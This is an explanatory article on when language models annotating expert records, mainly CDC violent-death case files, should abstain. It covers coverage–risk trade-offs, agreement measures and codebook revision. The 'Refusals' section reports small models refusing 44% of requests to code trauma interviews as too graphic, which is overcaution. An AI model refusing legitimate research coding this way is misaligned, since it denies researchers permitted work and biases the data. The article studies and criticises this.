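# When a language model should decline to label: abstention in high-stakes expert annotation and the trade between coverage and risk

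## What it means for a model to decline a label

Annotation means assigning structured labels to records such as case notes, reports or articles. Experts in public health, medicine, law and social services do a lot of it, because nobody can count what is in ten thousand case files until someone has labeled them. Large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, now do part of the work. A program gives the model a record and a question, and the model returns a label for nearly every record, including the ones it misreads.

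Selective prediction addresses that problem by accepting the model's label only when a confidence score reaches a set threshold. The score is meant to be higher when the label is more likely to be right. Below the threshold, the system abstains, which means it accepts no label and the record goes to a person or stays unlabelled. How worthwhile this is depends on how well the score tracks correctness, how serious an error would be, and whether the question has one right answer.

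### From a case file to a label

A medical examiner's file on a man's death might include a statement from his sister that he was in treatment for psychiatric problems, though she did not know which, and a toxicology report showing an antidepressant. An abstractor, a worker trained to enter such files into a database, has to answer a standard list of questions about the death. Each question is a variable, and one of them is whether the person had a current mental health problem.

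The abstractor answers from a codebook, the written definitions and rules for each variable. For violent deaths in the United States, that codebook is the *National Violent Death Reporting System Web Coding Manual* (2021) from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. Under the manual's rules, treatment for a mental health problem is enough for a "Yes", even if nobody recorded what the problem was, but a positive test for a psychiatric drug alone is not. The abstractor therefore enters a 1 based on the sister's remark.

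That 1 joins a national database. CDC intends the data for health officials, law enforcement, policy makers and the public, and above all for people who design prevention programmes. A wrong label distorts the counts they work from. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Misattributed Suicide Causes through Annotation Inconsistency Detection in Death Investigation Notes*, looked for inconsistent labels in the records of 267,804 suicides from 2003 to 2020. They trained a classifier to detect crises in the notes, then added one state's own records to its training data. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, rose by 5.4% on that state's records and fell by 1.1% on those of other states. This is roughly what one would expect if states apply the same codebook differently, though different habits of note-writing could also explain part of it. If states do code differently,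 some of the apparent difference between them in the causes of suicide comes from coding. Models may help to find inconsistent labels. *Uncovering Intervention Opportunities for Suicide Prevention with Language Model Assistants* (2025) treats a disagreement between model and abstractor as a flag for a label that does not match its narrative.

Language models can also make annotation worse. A tired abstractor makes scattered mistakes, but a model that reads every antidepressant in a toxicology report as a "Yes" makes the same mistake in the same direction in every file, so a larger dataset does not average it out.

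### Coverage and selective risk

Letting a classifier decline is an old idea. C. K. Chow published on it in 1957 and 1970, including a rule for when a pattern-recognition system should reject an input, and engineers still speak of the "reject option". The vocabulary of coverage and risk took its present form with El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. Their set-up is a pair. A predictor $f$ takes a record $x$ and returns a label $f(x)$. A selection rule $g$ takes the same record and returns 1 for accept or 0 for decline. Coverage is the share of records the rule accepts:

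$$\Phi(f,g) = \mathbb{E}[g(X)]$$

and selective risk is the error rate among accepted labels only:

$$R(f,g) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{\Phi(f,g)}$$

Here $X$ is a record drawn at random from those to be labeled, $Y$ is its correct label, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such records, and $\ell$ is the loss, which for annotation is usually 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one. The numerator counts errors only where $g$ is 1, so records the system declines to label don't count toward the risk.

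If the system accepts $a$ correct labels and $b$ incorrect ones in a batch of $N$ records, its coverage is $(a+b)/N$ and its selective risk is $b/(a+b)$. A system that declines everything has a selective risk of 0/0, which *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) treats as undefined rather than zero. The errors counted in $b$ are the dangerous ones because nobody is due to review a label once the system has accepted it. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) calls these failures "silent".

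In practice $g$ is nearly always a threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, accept an input $x$ when $\kappa(x) \geq \theta$, where $\kappa$ is the confidence score and $\theta$ the threshold. The predictor stays the same. Raising $\theta$ lowers coverage and, if the score is any good, tends to lower selective risk as well. The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as $\theta$ varies.

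### Ten records in order of confidence

Suppose a model and an expert each label the same ten files, which are then ranked by the model's confidence, highest first. The model is wrong on the files ranked 7, 9 and 10.

| Files accepted | Coverage | Errors accepted | Selective risk | Completed-dataset error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 7 | 70% | 1 | 14% | 10% |
| 8 | 80% | 1 | 12.5% | 10% |
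| 9 | 90% | 2 | 22% | 20% |
| 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% | 30% |

Completed-dataset error is the share of wrong labels among all ten files after experts have labelled the declined ones. The figures in that column are calculated as if experts made no mistakes, which is optimistic because the declined files may well be hard for people too. If the expert mislabels one of the two files declined at 80% coverage, the error in that row rises from 10% to 20%.

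Selective risk drops when the accepted set grows from seven files to eight, because the label at rank 8 is right and adds to the denominator but not the numerator. Any right label has this effect once the accepted set contains an error. With thousands of files each step is tiny, but the dip still matters when choosing a threshold. If the project tolerates a selective risk of 13%, going down the list and stopping at the first breach accepts six files, while looking for the largest set within the limit accepts eight. The second method also picks the threshold using the same labels that are used to show it meets the limit. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that when the loss does not move in one direction with the threshold, meeting the target on the sample in hand does not establish that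 new records will meet it.

At full coverage the risk is 30% whatever the score, because it depends only on the predictor. At lower coverage the score matters. A perfect score would have ranked the three errors 8th, 9th and 10th and kept the risk at zero up to seven files, though Geifman and El-Yaniv remark that nobody can expect to have one. A score unrelated to the errors leaves the expected risk at 30% at every coverage, so no threshold helps. It follows from an argument in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) that a project that requires a risk of at most 10% with such a score must decline every file. Real scores fall in between, and the choice of score can make a large difference. Geifman and El-Yaniv tried two confidence scores on the same network using ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into categories. At 60% coverage, one gave 10% error and the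 other more than 20%.

A project can choose its point on the curve by fixing either risk or coverage. An agency that has promised its funder an error rate fixes the risk and maximizes coverage. A team with two weeks of an expert's time knows how many files the expert can read, so it fixes the coverage and minimizes risk. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) states both as formal problems. In the ten-file example, if the expert has time for two files, coverage is 80% and risk is 12.5%.

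Coverage and accuracy on the answered questions mean little separately. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compare a hypothetical model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy to one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first gives fewer wrong answers (0.05% of all questions, against 8%), but the second gives more right ones (72%, against 4.95%). These figures don't show which model is better at choosing what to decline, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare systems at equal coverage.

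A model can also decline the right number of records but choose the wrong ones. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before answering, whether to attempt a question or hand it to a stronger system. One version attempted 82.4% of the mathematics problems, close to the 81.8% it could solve. Yet only 79.0% of its decisions were correct, slightly fewer than if it had attempted every problem.

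El-Yaniv and Wiener were most interested in the end of the curve where the system must never err. They showed that if the classifier comes from a finite list of candidates, the system can avoid errors by keeping every candidate that fits the training data and declining any record to which those candidates assign different labels. The guaranteed bound on the share of declined records then shrinks in proportion to $1/m$ as the number $m$ of training examples grows. This guarantee can fail for infinite families of classifiers. Even for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary, they found a case in which guaranteeing zero errors requires declining every record.

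Those results hold in a noise-free setting, where some classifier in the family gives every record its one right label. Case files don't meet that condition. Another variable in CDC's manual records whether the person had a depressed mood, and it counts "despondent" and "blue" but not "agitated" or "overwrought". A note that a man "had not been himself" uses none of the listed terms, so two careful abstractors could code it differently. If both readings are correct under the codebook, $\ell(f(X),Y)$ has no single correct $Y$. The formula still uses whichever label the expert entered, so if the model gives the other one, a defensible reading is counted as an error.

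### Declining a file, declining a variable, answering "unclear"

Research on the reject option usually gives two reasons for declining to label a file, which Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, call ambiguity and novelty. A file is ambiguous when its evidence supports more than one label. It is novel when it resembles little in the training data, such as a police form in a layout missing from that data. More labelled examples of that form would probably deal with the novelty, but they would do little to resolve an ambiguous file.

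A project can also take a whole variable away from the model. If the model and abstractors keep disagreeing about depressed mood, the team may decide that people will label it in every file. Then $g(x)=0$ for all $x$, so coverage is zero and selective risk is undefined. The team has to base this decision on evidence from many files, since a confidence score covers only one. This is also a reason to report coverage separately for each variable. If the model labels one variable in every file and another in none, pooled coverage is 50%, although coverage is 100% for the first variable and 0% for the second.

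A codebook label such as "unclear" or "unknown" is an answer, not an abstention. CDC's manual has a variable for the type of diagnosis, and coders enter 99, for "Unknown", if the file shows treatment for a mental health problem but gives no diagnosis. The correct label is therefore 99 for the man whose sister did not know what he was in treatment for. If the file had named schizophrenia, 99 would be wrong, and an accepted 99 would count towards selective risk like any other error. "Unclear" is a value of $f$ and abstention is a value of $g$, so a model can be quite sure that a file is unclear, or unsure whether it is.

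Using an "unknown" label in place of abstention keeps doubtful files from expert review. The mental health variable has only two codes, 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No, Not Available, Unknown", so 0 already covers a file that doesn't mention mental health. If an engineer instructs the model to enter 0 whenever it is in doubt, the doubtful files enter the database as accepted labels, alongside files where the investigator ruled a problem out, and no expert sees them. Measured coverage is then 100%, which overstates how many files the model could label with confidence.

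Research on chatbots defines abstention differently. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests for whether models hold back when a question has no definite answer, counts a response as abstention when it points out that the context lacks a key detail. An abstractor, however, may have a code for a missing detail, and entering that code completes the task.

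### Refusals

Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025) use the term even more broadly in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention in language models, where they define it as the refusal to answer a query. They consider the query (whether it has an answer), the model's knowledge (whether the model is confident enough) and human values (whether answering would do harm), and in their formula a system abstains fully when any of the three scores is zero. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a weapon is abstaining under this definition, and so is a system that withholds a doubtful label. This makes sense for a general assistant, because the user goes without an answer either way. The survey also lists PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with the labels "yes", "no" and "maybe", among its abstention tests, although in annotation "maybe" would be a third label rather than an abstention.

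The survey's definition of abstention is too broad for expert annotation because it groups refusals of harmful requests with abstentions due to low confidence. A refusal depends on what the text is about, whereas a low confidence score is supposed to depend on whether the label is right. Kirichenko and colleagues treat refusals based on policy, safety or copyright as separate from the abstention they study, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) tests the two behaviours separately because their causes differ.

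Public health and social service records are full of material that triggers safety refusals. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) asked two small open models to identify the themes in excerpts from interviews with 21 Black men who had survived firearm violence. Human coders coded the same interviews, but the models refused 44% of the requests on average. The most common stated reason was that the men's accounts of being hurt were too graphic. A racial slur in the transcript almost guaranteed a refusal, even though the speakers were not using it as an insult. Talk of sex or race, which the original interviewers had set out to study, also often led to a refusal. The refusals left out up to 65% of some men's experiences.

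The models were small Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and they were proposing themes rather than filling in fixed variables, so the 44% does not predict what a current large model would do with a codebook. Refusals by a larger model would still cause the same kind of loss. A refused file has no label, which lowers coverage, and no confidence score to rank it by, so lowering the threshold will not recover it. The missing files are the violent and sexually explicit ones, so in a study of violence they are not a random sample. Whatever the threshold, a project needs to log refusals under their own code and send those files to a person or another model.

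*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that different kinds of abstention correspond to partly shared directions in a model's internal activity. It cites earlier work in which refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety had distinct directions, but steering a model along either direction produced a similar trade-off between proper and excessive refusal. A team that tunes a model to abstain more often when it is uncertain should check whether the model has also started refusing to label the violent files.

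## Finding out which variables the model can label

A threshold is used to choose which files to accept within a single variable. If the model applies the wrong definition of that variable, the threshold only selects among bad labels. A team therefore first has to check, for each variable, how often the model's labels match those of trained people and why they differ. This requires a sample of files that people have labelled without seeing the model's answers. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, ask for a random sample of the material and coders who follow the same written instructions and work independently.

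### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of files on which two coders give the same label. It is easy to compute but can mislead, because coders agree on many files by chance. Two people who each enter "No" on 95% of files, without reading any of them, will agree about 90% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

$A_o$ is the observed agreement, and $A_e$ is the agreement expected if each coder assigned labels at their own usual rates without regard to the file. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0.

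Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed share of disagreements, and $D_e$ is the share we would expect if we pooled all the coders' labels and reassigned them at random. For a yes/no variable with $n$ labels in the pool, of which $n_Y$ are "Yes" and $n_N$ are "No", $D_e = 2n_Y n_N / (n(n-1))$. Alpha also works with more than two coders, missing labels and ordered categories, which is a large part of why Hayes and Krippendorff want it as the standard measure. They object to kappa because its baseline depends on how often each coder uses each label. If one coder says "Yes" far more often than the other, expected agreement falls and kappa rises, even though a reliability test should penalize that kind of systematic difference.

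Raw agreement is most misleading when a label is rare. Suppose an abstractor and the model each enter "Yes" on 50 of 1,000 files, but only 20 of those files are the same. They agree on 940 files, or 94%. Kappa and alpha are both 0.37, close to the 40% of the abstractor's "Yes" labels that the model also found. A model that answered "No" to everything would have higher raw agreement, 95%, but a kappa of 0 and an alpha slightly below it. Raw agreement is high in both cases because almost all of it comes from files that both labeled "No", so a low alpha next to a high percentage does not indicate a fault in the statistic.

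*K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) gives the customary cut-offs from the 2019 edition of Krippendorff's textbook. An alpha of 0.80 or more is satisfactory, 0.67 to 0.79 supports only tentative conclusions, and anything lower is poor. These are conventions, and Krippendorff had earlier called even 0.80 a fairly low standard. An estimate near a cut-off also needs an interval around it. In Hayes and Krippendorff's worked example, five coders rated 40 newspaper articles and reached an alpha of 0.76. Resampling the ratings gave a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.81. The true value had a 95% probability of being below 0.80 and about a 1% probability of being below 0.70.

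### Fifty variables in violent-death records

The most detailed test of this kind on expert records is *Uncovering Intervention Opportunities for Suicide Prevention with Language Model Assistants*, by Jaspreet Ranjit and colleagues. They took 50 yes/no variables from the National Violent Death Reporting System, 36 on the circumstances of a suicide and 14 on crises shortly before it. For each variable they drew 500 cases, half of which abstractors had labelled "Yes". The model read a prompt adapted from the official codebook and two short narratives, one based on the coroner's or medical examiner's records and one on the police's. It had to reason in writing before giving a label. Because the records are sensitive, the researchers ran only open-weight models on their own machines.

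Llama-3-70B, the best of five models, matched the abstractors on 85% of labels on average, and the weakest matched them on 71%. Agreement varied widely between variables. It was highest on firearm circumstances, such as whether someone pulled a trigger unintentionally, and low on mental health. The table gives some of the published rates for Llama-3-70B, along with the kappa and alpha derived from them.

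| Variable | Agreement | Abstractor's "Yes" labels the model also gave | Abstractor's "No" labels the model changed to "Yes" | Kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger pulled unintentionally | 97.8% | 98.4% | 2.8% | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| School problem | 92.6% | 99.6% | 14.4% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Depressed mood | 73.2% | 50.8% | 4.4% | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Mental health problem | 67.2% | 35.2% | 0.8% | 0.34 | 0.27 |
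| Family stressor | 66.2% | 59.2% | 26.8% | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Other relationship problem | 62.4% | 96.4% | 71.6% | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Circumstances known | 61.4% | 23.2% | 0.4% | 0.23 | 0.10 |

When the abstractor's labels in a sample are split equally between "Yes" and "No", chance agreement is always 50%, so an average agreement of 85% corresponds to an average kappa of 0.70, well short of 0.80. Hayes and Krippendorff warned about the gap between kappa and alpha that appears in the lower rows. It is widest where the model assigns one label much more often than the other.

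The direction of the errors matters as much as their number. For mental health problems, the model missed nearly two thirds of the abstractors' "Yes" labels, but about 98% of its own "Yes" labels in the balanced sample matched the abstractor's. A project might reasonably accept those labels and have a person review every "No". For "other relationship problems", the pattern is reversed, and the model's "Yes" labels are the less reliable ones.

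Errors in the last row also affect the figures for other variables. CDC's analysts exclude deaths with no known circumstances from the denominator for circumstance figures, as they did in *Intimate Partner Violence–Related Homicides of Hispanic and Latino Persons*. A model that recognizes only 23% of the deaths with known circumstances would wrongly exclude the rest and shift the percentages for every other circumstance.

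Balanced samples make sense for studying rare labels, since a random thousand files may contain only a dozen examples. But the resulting agreement describes a population in which half the deaths involve, say, a school problem. *Comparing LLM and Fine-Tuned Model Performance on NVDRS Circumstance Extraction* (Martin, Feng and Peng, 2026) used the same records, and 2,625 of the 191,696 narratives in its training data, or about 1.4%, had that label. If the model's error rates from the table carry over to that mix, raw agreement falls from 93% to 86%, kappa from 0.85 to 0.14, and only about 9% of the model's "Yes" labels match an abstractor's. Answering "No" every time would give 98.6% agreement. Automating this variable because it did well in the balanced test would therefore add many false school problems to the database.

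Ranjit and colleagues also tested the models on a random sample of 1,000 narratives. Llama-3-70B still agreed with abstractors 82% of the time, but agreement fell far more for two smaller models, from 71% to 54% for Llama-3-8B and from 73% to 56% for Qwen2.5-7B. Such drops would be expected if these models answer "Yes" too often, because most correct answers in the random sample are "No". A team can combine both kinds of sample by estimating the two error rates on a balanced one and then weighting them by how common the label is in the real files.

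Newer models have improved more on the easy variables than on the hard ones. Martin and colleagues tested 25 circumstances, normally with 100 positive and 100 negative narratives for each. On job problems, the F1 score rose from 0.921 with Llama-3-70B to 0.980 with GPT-5.2, a much later model. On depressed mood, it rose from 0.742 to 0.797 with the same two models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.748. Answering "Yes" to every narrative in such a sample would score 0.667. Models released since then may do better, and a team can rerun the test in an afternoon, but it can't assume that a stronger model labels a particular variable reliably.

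### What an expert found in the disagreements

The abstractor's label is the standard for all these figures. To check it, Ranjit and colleagues chose six low-agreement variables and drew 150 cases where Llama-3-70B and the abstractor disagreed and 150 where they agreed. A suicide prevention expert with 15 years of experience labelled all 300 without seeing either label. The expert found the abstractor's label inconsistent with the narrative in 38% of the disagreements. The same was true in 13% of the agreements, where the model had made the same apparent mistake as the abstractor.

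Those two rates are enough to estimate how often each side matches the expert. For example, the two sides might agree on 65% of cases for a variable, which is within the range of the six. When they agree, both match the expert 87% of the time. When they disagree, exactly one matches the expert, because there are only two labels, and it is the model 38% of the time.

$$\text{Model: } 0.65 \times 0.87 + 0.35 \times 0.38 \approx 0.70$$

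$$\text{Abstractor: } 0.65 \times 0.87 + 0.35 \times 0.62 \approx 0.78$$

The model is therefore somewhat better than its 65% agreement suggests, and the abstractor is much worse than a gold standard. Sampling error alone makes both estimates uncertain by about four points either way. The review also pooled its six variables, although the model errs in opposite directions on some of them, so 70% may be far off for any single variable. The only expert read the narratives but not the records the abstractors had worked from, and a second expert might have sided with the abstractors more often or less often.

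By the same arithmetic, rereading only the disagreements on these variables would mean rereading 35% of the files and would uncover about 61% of the labels that the expert considers inconsistent. Most of the flags would be false alarms. Using agreement as proof that a label is right would work less well, since 13% of the agreed labels would still be wrong by the expert's reading. This fits the advice of Ranjit and colleagues, who see the model as a possible second reader for high-agreement variables but warn against relying on it for low-agreement ones, particularly those about mental health. They want models to flag very uncertain predictions or abstain, even if that reduces coverage.

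Earlier work on the same records found that abstractors missed family relationship crises far more often than they recorded ones that the narratives didn't support. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers repeatedly on different parts of the data and flagged cases where the predictions repeatedly differed from the abstractor's label. In Ohio this flagged 159 of 1,077 labels for such crises. Two trained annotators, whose agreement reached a kappa of 0.893, reread those cases and confirmed 89 mistakes. In 87 of them the abstractor had entered 0 although the narrative described a crisis. Correcting the labels raised a new classifier's F1 score on other states' records from 0.691 to 0.733. Because the 159 labels were selected as likely mistakes, the share that were wrong can't be used to estimate the error rate in the whole database. But since most of the confirmed mistakes were missed crises,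 some of a model's apparent false positives on this variable will be correct.

### Four reasons for low agreement

Once a team has set aside plain mistakes in the original labels, low agreement has four possible causes. The model may have misread a clear case, the codebook may be vague, or the text may lack the evidence the abstractor relied on. The judgement may also be contestable, so that careful people still read the same evidence differently. The team can't identify the cause from the percentage alone, and each cause needs a different remedy.

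The team can tell them apart with a modest amount of extra labelling. It takes perhaps 100 files on which the model and the abstractor disagree, and two trained coders independently label them from the same text the model saw. The coders then label the files again with access to the complete file. Where they still disagree, each coder names the codebook rule behind their label, and the team rewrites any unclear rules and tests them on new files.

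| Cause | What the coders' labels show | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | From the model's text alone, both coders reach the abstractor's label | A different model or prompt |
| Vague codebook | The coders disagree, but a clearer rule brings them together on new files | Rewriting the rule |
| Missing evidence | The coders agree on the short text, then change their label after seeing the full file | Giving the model more of the file |
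| Contestable judgement | The coders still disagree with the full file and the clearer rule | Keeping the variable away from forced machine labels |

Asking the model again does not replace this test. Ranjit and colleagues varied Llama-3-70B's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, between 0.2 and 0.7 and got identical answers 99% of the time. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, would call this stability, where one coder repeats their own labels. He distinguishes it from replicability, where different coders reach the same labels, and from accuracy, where the labels match a trusted standard. Stability is the weakest evidence of the three. A model that misses a psychiatric history at every temperature is perfectly stable, and repeated sampling would make its wrong answer look confident.

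Some of the low agreement on mental health is clearly due to errors by Llama-3-70B. Given the same narratives and codebook, Qwen2.5-14B agreed with abstractors on about 75% of the mental health labels, compared with 67% for Llama-3-70B, which has five times as many parameters. The evidence for the extra matches must have been in the text or in some pattern correlated with it.

To find out why the model mislabeled mental health problems and depressed mood, Ranjit and colleagues report reading its written reasoning for 25 missed cases and 25 false alarms on each variable. In 88% of the missed cases, only one of the two narratives contained the relevant evidence. Under CDC's rule, a circumstance counts if either the coroner's or the police report indicates it, so it should not matter if the other report doesn't mention it. One possible fix, which the researchers did not test, is to run the model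 on each narrative separately and enter "Yes" if either run finds evidence. They also did not report how often only one narrative contains the evidence when the model answers correctly. If that figure is also close to 88%, the split between narratives explains little about why the model misses cases.

In 70% of the false alarms, the model cited financial stress, substance use, conflict with other people or similar circumstances, which the codebook does not accept as signs of a mental health problem. This figure is harder to rely on because the published error rates imply only 2 false alarms on mental health problems and 11 on depressed mood in the balanced sample, fewer than the 50 that the researchers say they read.

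**Missing evidence.** *Surveillance for Violent Deaths* (Fowler, Vos and colleagues, 2026) explains that abstractors write the brief narratives themselves, working from death certificates, coroner or medical examiner records and police reports. An abstractor may therefore enter "Yes" because of a line on page 40 of a police report and leave that line out of the narrative. No model can recover it from the narrative alone. The expert in the blind review could not have seen it either, so some of the labels that the expert found inconsistent may have been right on the full record, which only someone with access to that record can check.

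**Vague codebook.** A codebook can also leave out conventions that abstractors learned in training. Martin and colleagues may have found an example when they compared the large models with RoBERTa, a much smaller model they had trained on abstractors' past labels. RoBERTa scored 0.839 on depressed mood, compared with 0.797 for GPT-5.2 with the full coding guidance. On physical health problems, RoBERTa scored 0.925, compared with 0.820 for the best large model. If the evidence were absent from the narratives, training on more of them should not have helped so much. RoBERTa had tens of thousands of examples of each label and may have learned rules that the manual does not spell out. It may equally have learned how abstractors write when they have a "Yes" in mind, since the same person writes the narrative and assigns the label.

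**Contestable judgement.** Diagnosing this requires at least two competent people to label the same files separately. Agreement between a model and a single abstractor is not enough. If two abstractors agree on depressed mood in only 73% of files, a model that agrees with them 73% of the time has reached the human level and may have no room to improve. If they agree in 95% of files, the same model is below the human level. Ranjit and colleagues give no such figures for the 50 variables, but the data to compute them should exist. Fowler and colleagues report that each state programme must have more than one abstractor recode at least 5% of its cases every year. For 2023, with 72,093 deaths in the system outside Puerto Rico, that would be about 3,600 deaths. The agreement rate on those files for each variable would be the most useful figure missing from this literature. Where agreement stays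 low despite a clear codebook and complete files, the likely explanation is rating indeterminacy, which means that more than one label is a correct reading.

### What a better codebook repairs

Ranjit and colleagues built a procedure for improving the instructions when agreement is low. It starts with a prompt that contains little more than the variable's name and its possible labels. The model labels five narratives, an expert corrects the wrong labels and explains each correction, and the model rewrites the codebook to include the explanations. The cycle repeats until the labels reach a target accuracy or the expert's budget runs out.

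They first tried this without a human expert on 12 existing variables, four each with low, medium and high agreement. They used the abstractors' labels as the corrections and the model's earlier reasoning as the explanations, taking that reasoning only from cases the model had labelled correctly under the official codebook. After up to 150 narratives per variable, average agreement on the test narratives was about 80% with the generated codebooks, compared with about 75% with the official ones.

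A five-point gain from such easy material suggests that the official wording was part of the problem, at least for this model. But the experiment measured agreement with abstractors, which a codebook can improve while changing what the variable means. The official rule for childhood abuse covers abuse or neglect that the victim suffered as a child. Under the generated rule, the model should also enter "Yes" if the report suggests an abusive relationship in adulthood, for instance through restraining orders. Someone studying the long-term effects of child abuse would get a dataset that also counted abusive relationships in adulthood. An expert would quickly notice this change by reading the new codebook, but might never detect it from the agreement score.

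More detailed guidance can also make labeling worse. Martin and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 either only the name of a circumstance or the manual's definition, rules and examples. The full guidance raised the average F1 score by just 2.8 points, but the effect varied greatly between variables.

| Circumstance | F1, name only | F1, full guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Household substance abuse | 0.309 | 0.812 |
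| Disaster exposure | 0.830 | 0.942 |
| Depressed mood | 0.762 | 0.797 |
| Caregiver burden | 0.954 | 0.901 |
| Other addiction | 0.784 | 0.675 |

The codebook improved the model's labels for household substance abuse. This circumstance applies only when the victim is a child and someone else in the household uses the substance, which the name doesn't indicate. Without the rule, the model tended to count any substance use. The confidence intervals with and without the codebook are wide because positive cases are very rare, but they don't overlap. For other addictions, Martin and colleagues suspect that the model took the codebook's examples too literally and rejected valid cases that did not resemble them.

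They also tried to predict from the manual alone which variables need its full guidance in the prompt. Their score is higher when the manual's examples of "No" nearly qualify as "Yes", as with a couple who argued constantly but had no specific argument before the death. Choosing prompts by this score gave the better one for 18 of the 25 circumstances, and for 13 of 15 once they excluded near ties. Depressed mood had one of the two highest scores, and the full guidance did help there, but only by 3.5 points, although this variable most needed improvement. A project with labelled files can skip the prediction and test both prompts on each variable.

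The procedure saved the most time on a new variable, which had no official codebook to improve. Ranjit and colleagues wanted to know how many people who died by suicide had been in contact with a lawyer, since lawyers might be trained to recognize the risk. Using the conventional method, three annotators needed about four weeks and 350 narratives to settle the definitions. With the model rewriting the codebook, the expert needed 3.5 hours and 125 narratives. The two codebooks performed about equally on 634 test narratives. The average F1 score was 0.80 with the generated codebook and 0.78 with the manual one, compared with 0.57 with no codebook.

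The three annotators reached an alpha of 0.88 on those test narratives, comfortably above the usual cut-off, but they had first spent several meetings settling their differences. Krippendorff warns that coders who discuss how to interpret the instructions show deceptively high agreement, because part of their shared understanding is not written down. New coders with only the codebook might do worse. The same expert led the development of the manual codebook and gave the feedback for the generated one, so it is not surprising that the two produced similar labels.

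With the generated codebook, Llama-3-70B found contact with a lawyer in 12.7% of about 756,000 narratives, or about 96,000. In nearly all of these the contact was implicit, meaning the model inferred it from something like a pending divorce or criminal charges. Explicit contact appeared in 0.53% of all narratives, or about 4,000, and a researcher who does not accept the inference would count only those. Agreement among coders who make the same inference, however strong, cannot show which count to use.

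## Choosing between a forced label, an abstention and a record of disagreement

Some variables, including many in medicine, stay contentious after a team has rewritten the codebook and given everyone the full file. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, cite research in which pathologists reached 75% concordance on breast biopsies overall, but only 48% on borderline cases of atypia, where cells look abnormal without being clearly cancerous. They also cite the field trials of DSM-5, the American handbook of psychiatric diagnoses, in which reliability (kappa) for major depression was 0.28 despite structured criteria.

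When experts disagree about a variable, a project can force one label onto every file, leave some files unlabelled, or record the disagreement. The choice depends largely on whether the experts are making mistakes about a question with one answer or the file supports more than one answer. The project can't tell which is true from the agreement rate alone.

### What 70% agreement can mean

Suppose two experts agree on 70% of files for a yes/no variable. Assume for now that every file has one right label, that the experts are equally accurate, and that their errors are independent. They agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, so each expert's accuracy $p$ satisfies

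$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.70, \qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2(0.70)-1}}{2} \approx 0.82$$

A perfect model would therefore disagree with either expert on 18% of files. If the project treats that expert's labels as the truth, it will report an 18% error rate for a model that makes no errors. More generally, a model with true accuracy $q$ matches the expert with probability $qp + (1-q)(1-p)$, so a model that is right 90% of the time appears right 75% of the time.

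A model can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other, though many researchers assume it cannot. In this example, the perfect model matches each expert on 82% of files, while the experts match each other on 70%. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) reached the same conclusion from a large set of simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) treats accuracy against pooled human labels as one case of a lower bound on true accuracy.

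The independence assumption is optimistic because experts tend to make mistakes on the same difficult files. In the violent-death records, even some labels that the model and the abstractor agreed on were inconsistent with the narrative. If two experts share some of their mistakes, 70% agreement implies that each is right less than 82% of the time. Sharing those mistakes also inflates a model's score, since they are counted as correct.

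If the only problem is that experts make independent slips, adding more experts will fix it. The perfect model would match the majority label of three such experts on 91% of files, and that of five on 95%.

Now suppose that some files don't have one right label. All experts agree on 40% of the files, but the other 60% support both labels, and half of all experts would enter "Yes" on them and half "No". Two experts again agree on 70% of files (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.5). But no model can be expected to match an expert on more than 70%, and a bigger panel doesn't help, because the majority on an evenly divided file depends on who happens to be on the panel.

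Collecting ten labels per file on a small set would help show whether annotators disagree because of independent slips or because many files support both labels. If the cause is independent slips, most files would split roughly 8 to 2. If many files support both labels, some files would get unanimous votes and others would get votes scattered around 5 to 5. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites a study of textual inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, in which disagreement persisted as more ratings came in and noise alone could not explain it.

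A check that takes less work is to have the same expert relabel some files a few weeks later. *Consistency is Key* (2023) argues that measuring agreement both within and between annotators helps to separate the sources of variation. An expert who contradicts their own earlier labels as often as a colleague's is making careless mistakes or choosing arbitrarily between two acceptable labels. If they repeat their own labels but keep contradicting the colleague, they are interpreting the codebook consistently, but differently from the colleague.

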